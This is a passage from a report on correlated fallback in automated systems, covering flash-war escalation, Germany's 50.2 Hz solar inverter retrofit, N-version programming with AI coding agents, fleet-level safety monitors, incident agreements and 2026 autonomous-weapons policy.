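The strongest objection to the flash-war argument is that weapons have to travel and they run out, whereas market orders cross a continent in milliseconds and cost almost nothing to send. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. If each side waits for one attack to land before launching the next, only three attacks fit into an hour, which leaves time for the two sides to talk by telephone. But two drone swarms 500 metres apart, flying at each other at 50 metres per second, meet in five seconds. The flash-war argument therefore applies mainly to forces already in close contact, the case Altmann and Sauer describe. Jamming, targeting radars and cyberattacks also act at once over long distances, though on their own they destroy much less.

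Political decisions slow escalation further. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 American sailors. The United States accepted that the attack was a mistake and did not go to war with Iraq. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village, and NATO governments waited for evidence, which pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Governments can tolerate a lot of accidental violence when they want to, so machines could fight a flash skirmish without starting a war.

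But in both cases the shooting had stopped before the politicians met. If automated forces kept exchanging fire while leaders waited for reports, the leaders might face fifty destroyed aircraft instead of one damaged ship and have no way to order a pause that the other side would also observe. This was part of Scharre's worry in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he asked how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speed.

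Sceptics can also reject the market analogy. Markets depend on trading programs acting all day, so the programs' withdrawal did the damage in 2010. Weapons rarely fire, so a monitor that makes a weapon hold fire returns it to its normal state, and if one side stops shooting, half of any exchange of fire ends. On this view, correlated fallback is the best possible outcome in a flash war, because the more machines fall back, the faster the fighting stops.

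This objection is right about fallbacks that hold fire during a battle neither side wants, and it is the best reason to build them. It is less convincing about an armed standoff before any fighting, when forces guarding a border or a strait deter attack by being present. If they all drop out at once while the other side stays active, the other side could take the guarded place far more easily than anyone intended, somewhat as Procter & Gamble's shares sold at prices nobody intended when market makers withdrew in the 2010 flash crash. The objection also assumes that the fallback is to hold fire, although an air-defence unit's verified safe behaviour may be to shoot.

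Automation may also remove some human causes of escalation. ECFR's *Flash Wars* accepts that automated systems could set each other off in a chain, but notes that machines don't make emotional mistakes in the heat of battle. Others argue that uncrewed systems are less escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. The Forge, an Australian military education site, presents this argument alongside the opposing claim that such systems destabilise. Losing a drone gives a government less reason for revenge than losing a pilot, but the government may also be more willing to send a drone, which Altmann and Sauer count as a risk.

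The danger also depends on who the opponents are. Altmann and Sauer concede that the escalatory mechanism does not arise when only one side has autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks but concludes that stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, each side's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A country whose submarines would survive any first strike has little need to let machines respond within seconds. This reasoning does not apply to drones and ships facing each other at close range, because a side that waits to respond may lose its swarm.

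## Design rules and agreements that reduce the risk

An operator can make correlated fallback less likely without help from rivals. The largest fleet on which anyone has tried this is Germany's solar panels, whose inverters used to shut off at the same grid frequency, 50.2 hertz.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use. Rules from 2005 and 2006 required every generator on Germany's low-voltage network to switch off at once if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible at the time, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

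An inverter that switches off during a surplus helps the grid slightly, but if all of them switch off at once, the surplus becomes a shortage. The German economy ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* said this could be like losing 9 to 13 large power plants. The reserve for the interconnected European grid could cover a loss of 3 GW.

The retrofit ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), took effect on 26 July 2012 and gave grid operators three years to change existing inverters, except those in small rooftop systems. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for power networks, had counted about 315,000 low-voltage installations that needed the change, with a combined output of about 9 GW. The aim of the retrofit was to make inverters switch off at different frequencies, according to *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung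 (SysStabV)* (2012), a notice to owners from the local utility Stadtwerke Flensburg.

Suppose the new thresholds lie evenly between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. The share of inverters that has switched off at frequency f is then

(f − 50.3)/1.2.

At 50.5 Hz, 1.5 GW of the 9 GW has disconnected, and the European reserve can cover the loss until the frequency passes 50.7 Hz. The last column of the table shows a different remedy, in which every inverter stays connected and cuts its output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz.

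| Frequency (Hz) | Lost with one threshold at 50.2 (GW) | Lost with spread thresholds (GW) | Lost with gradual reduction (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50.7 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 51.0 | 9 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

Spreading the thresholds works especially well here because each inverter that switches off lowers the frequency, which makes the next one less likely to follow. In the Blue Cut fire, by contrast, each inverter that stopped pushed the frequency towards the trip point. Spread thresholds would still turn one large jump into many small ones, but the small ones could trigger each other.

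The same idea would have helped Virginia's data centres in 2024. If the owners had divided the sites that disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip evenly between limits of three, four, five and six dips, only half of their demand would have disconnected, because the count never went above four.

### When the threshold is a real safety limit

Germany could raise its thresholds because 50.2 Hz was a regulatory choice and the inverters could run safely above it. A safety limit set by physics leaves less room to adjust. The vehicle braking for a wall from 20 m/s needs 42.8 metres to stop, so an engineer may make some vehicles trip farther from the wall than that, but none closer.

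Suppose the 500 cars that stop when visibility drops below 50 metres really do need at least 50 metres. The fleet operator can then spread their thresholds only upwards, for example evenly from 50 to 90 metres. If visibility falls by a metre a minute, 12 or 13 cars stop each minute for 40 minutes, and 30 remote operators who each handle one request a minute can keep up. With a single threshold, all 500 requests arrive together and the last car waits about 17 minutes. All 500 cars stop either way, so spreading the thresholds only gains time. The drawback is that when visibility is 70 metres, half the fleet stands idle on a road where it could safely drive.

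### Slowing down before stopping

A graded fallback reduces a unit's activity in steps or continuously. German solar inverters now work this way. "The higher the frequency rises, the more the inverter reduces its feed-in power," Bernd Engel of the Technical University of Braunschweig told Clean Energy Wire. This behaviour has been required in new inverters across Europe since 2018, and the outlet reports that it has already helped steady the grid's frequency on some occasions. This is the best evidence from a real fleet for any measure in this section.

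For a car, grading means slowing as visibility falls. A car that needs 42.8 metres to stop from 20 m/s needs 11.4 metres from 10 m/s, so in fog with 30 metres of visibility it can continue at the lower speed instead of stopping. One formula covers every speed here, but in other machines each intermediate stage may need its own proof, and so may the switches between stages. A slow car among fast ones is also a hazard, though usually a smaller one than a stationary car.

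### Returning to normal

If every inverter reconnected as soon as the frequency fell below its threshold, the surplus would come back and they would all switch off again. To prevent this, FNN considered either letting an inverter reconnect only after the frequency had dropped to 50.05 Hz or making it wait 30 seconds.

After a fixed wait, units that left service together also return together. Random waits spread out their return. If 9 GW of solar power returned after random delays of up to ten minutes, supply would rise by about 0.9 GW a minute, which the rest of the grid could adjust to. The average unit would spend an extra five minutes out of service. Waymo did something similar manually when it sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

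A minimum time in each mode also stops a machine from switching back and forth. Designers can safely require at least a minute in fallback if the baseline controller can keep the machine safe for that long. A minimum time under the advanced controller is unsafe because the machine may need to trip before it ends. A strict condition for returning to the advanced controller, as in Distributed Simplex, has much the same effect without delaying a trip.

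A minimum time in fallback can backfire between opponents. In the earlier example, each of two machines fell back whenever the other had been in fallback a second before, and a one-second false alarm made them take turns in fallback. If each also had to stay in fallback for at least two seconds, the same alarm would lock both there.

### Separate groups

An operator can also divide a fleet into groups, each with its own software release and data link. Suppose a release has a 1% chance each day of containing a fault that stops every car running it. With one release for all 500 cars, the whole fleet stops on 1% of days. With five independent releases, each running on 100 cars, at least one group stops on about 4.9% of days, and all five stop together about once in ten billion days. An average of five cars stop per day in both cases.

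Real releases are far from independent, so the ten billion figure does not hold, but using separate groups does limit the damage from a single faulty update. Each district should have cars from every group, because otherwise one bad release could still block part of a city. The drawbacks are that the operator must test and maintain five versions and that a safety repair reaches some cars later than others.

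Dividing a fleet into groups doesn't help against a cause that affects every group. The solar plants that tripped in the Blue Cut fire had inverters from ten manufacturers. If every drone in a swarm relies on satellite navigation, five radio links will not protect the swarm from a jammer that blocks satellite signals.

### Does independently written software fail independently?

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested engineers' long-held hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification. The programs read radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random ones. The programs were individually very reliable, but on 1,255 of the random tests at least two of them failed, compared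 with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

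Most of the shared failures came from one test in the specification, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues still found that running three programs and taking the majority answer reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures in the pool. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting does little against the shared geometry mistake, since two programs that both make it will outvote a third that is right. These results come from one specification, and a different task might give different numbers.

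Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the problem as a formula. If b is the chance that one program errs in a given situation and t the chance that its checker misses the error, the chance that an error gets through is

E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same situations are hard for both. Suppose each has a 1% error rate overall. If their errors were independent, one situation in 10,000 would get past both. If all the errors fell in the hardest 5% of situations, where each errs 20% of the time, the rate would be one in 500. Ghanem argues that separate companies no longer guarantee separate errors when their AI tools learned from the same public code. That matters for runtime assurance if one family of models writes both the advanced controller and the monitor. Ghanem sees formal proof as one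 way to restore independence for the faults it covers, which is an argument for keeping the baseline controller small and verified.

Diverse software helps even less when no bug causes the correlated fallback. In the 2026 experiment, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes, so all 27 gave the same answer to every test. Five perfect implementations of "stop when visibility falls below 50 metres" will likewise stop five groups of cars at the same moment. To prevent that, the operator has to vary the rule itself.

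### Variation and proofs that assume identical units

The Distributed Simplex theorem assumes that all units are identical and follow the same switching rule. Varying the rule only in the cautious direction avoids much of the conflict with this assumption. In the head-on example, both units must trip when the barrier function h falls below 1.79. If one trips at 2.5, it is briefly the only unit in fallback, and the proof already covers mixed pairs. A unit that tripped at 1.2 would break the proof, since its neighbour relies on it to brake in time.

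Units must use the same minimum distance and braking assumptions, or their two half-constraints won't add up to a whole one. They must also run their checks at the same moment, so an operator can't randomise the timing. A workable rule is to let two software releases differ in how early they fall back and how late they return, but keep everything a neighbour depends on fixed. There appears to be no published test of this on a Distributed Simplex group, and earlier fallbacks would probably make its flocks spend more time off task. Methods for allocating responsibility between pairs are a more general solution when units differ in what they can physically do.

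### A monitor for the whole fleet

A single unit's monitor doesn't track how many other units are in fallback, but a fleet-level monitor can. When fog is on the way, it could call cars in early, in batches, which would have the same effect as spread thresholds without reducing service on clear days. It could also hold back units that are ready to return until there is room for them. Waymo's new alert for surges in requests and its ability to mark a whole region as blacked out are a simple version of this on a real fleet.

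A drone show in Melbourne in July 2023 illustrates the limits of fallbacks designed for single drones. According to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, a technical glitch made as many as 440 of 500 drones attempt emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water. An emergency landing is a sensible fallback over an empty field and a poor one over a river. TII wants runtime assurance to cover whole fleets, but lists unreliable links between drones and computation that grows rapidly with fleet size among the obstacles.

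The strongest evidence for central control is the spacecraft study by Dunlap and colleagues, but their central filter had perfect information. In the field, the link to the central monitor may fail first, and a monitor that can stop every unit can stop them all by mistake. An opponent would also have a single target.

Designers can limit these dangers by restricting what the monitor may do. If it can only ask units to fall back sooner or return later, a unit that misses a message still follows its own verified rule. Waymo's blackout marking goes beyond this limit by letting cars skip a check they would otherwise make, so a false marking could remove protection across a whole district.

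### Making a fallback recognisable to an opponent

An opponent also has to interpret a fleet's fallback. In the earlier numerical example, side B would strike while A's machines were holding fire if B thought an attack by A was more than 12.5% likely. A could lower B's fear by signalling the fallback clearly, for example by sending an agreed radio code, switching off targeting radars or turning away from the border.

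The sign has to be believable. Suppose B puts the chance of attack at 5% if the sign is genuine and 50% if it is a trick. B then waits only if it is at least 83% sure that the sign is genuine. A radio code is easy to fake, so it may not make B that sure. Flying out of range is harder to fake because it makes the machines less dangerous for a while.

A recognisable fallback also shows an opponent who wants to attack exactly when half the fleet has stopped defending itself. The measure is therefore much better suited to rivals who both fear an accidental war than to a country that expects a deliberate attack. There is no public record of its use between opposing automated fleets.

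A force can also cap its automatic launches without the other side's agreement. In the earlier example, a mistaken launch of four drones grew until both sides had launched everything. If A's software never launches more than ten drones in reply without a human order, B's replies, at 1.25 times as many, level off at 12 or 13. But A then meets a real attack by fifty drones with only ten until somebody gives that order.

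### Incident agreements

The usual model for an agreement is the Incidents at Sea accord, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their warships. It required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. It also provided for shared signals, advance notice of dangerous exercises, and a yearly meeting of the two navies to review recent incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

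The accord limited behaviour that the other side could see and left weapons and tactics secret. The same approach suits runtime assurance, where a safety layer has to assume how hard the opponent's machine may accelerate, and an agreement could make that assumption a promise. In the earlier braking example, no distance was enough against the most hostile opponent, but 20 metres is enough if both sides keep a promise to stay below 2.5 m/s² when near each other. Both fleets' safety layers would then trip less often, and each side could check the other's compliance with its own radar.

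A promise to stay within a limit may fail just when it matters, because a machine under attack or with a software fault may exceed the limit without anyone deciding to, whereas ships' officers in 1972 could use judgement. The yearly meetings worked partly because naval officers trusted each other's accounts of what had happened. Similar meetings about automated forces would need reliable logs. It is also unclear how many incidents the accord prevented, since relations between the two countries improved in the same years.

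Two forces could go further by agreeing that, after a set number of shots, both sides' machines would hold fire for a minute while officers talked. A futures exchange imposed a pause on trading in 2010, but battles have no central body that could do the same. The agreement would be easy to break, because a side that kept shooting would gain an advantage. Letting each side shoot down incoming weapons during the pause would reduce that advantage. No opposing forces appear to have adopted an automatic pause of this kind.

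### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, already contains a fallback rule. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) noted that the earlier version limited only the time, not the area. He also noted that testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, where the older wording was "ensure".

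In this report's terms, the weapon either holds fire or hands control to a person. The rule applies to each weapon separately, so if a jammer kept a hundred weapons from finishing their engagements, all hundred could comply by asking their operators for input in the same second, creating a queue like Waymo's.

The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons, but it exempts some of the systems most likely to react to an opponent automatically. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and drones against sudden or massed attacks need no such review, and neither do autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which seem to include jammers. The exemptions make sense for weapons that have to react in seconds, but they mean that no senior official has to consider how these systems would interact with a rival's.

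A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was in early September, so the 2023 wording may not last.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into a draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository recorded how many units fell back at once, it could provide the data outsiders now lack for estimating correlation.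 The office that would test these weapons against "adaptive adversaries" faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

International rules are further off. Most talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva launch negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

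Løvold (2026) followed the drafting for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By the last night, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia still objected. At about 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

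The dispute was mainly about whether machines may kill without human control. A treaty requiring a person to approve each attack would also slow at least the attacks in a flash war, but it would not settle how one side's fallback should look to the other or when both should pause. Settling those matters doesn't require agreement among 128 countries. The 1972 accord needed only two navies, which shared an interest in avoiding collisions and kept it in force through some of the worst years of the Cold War.
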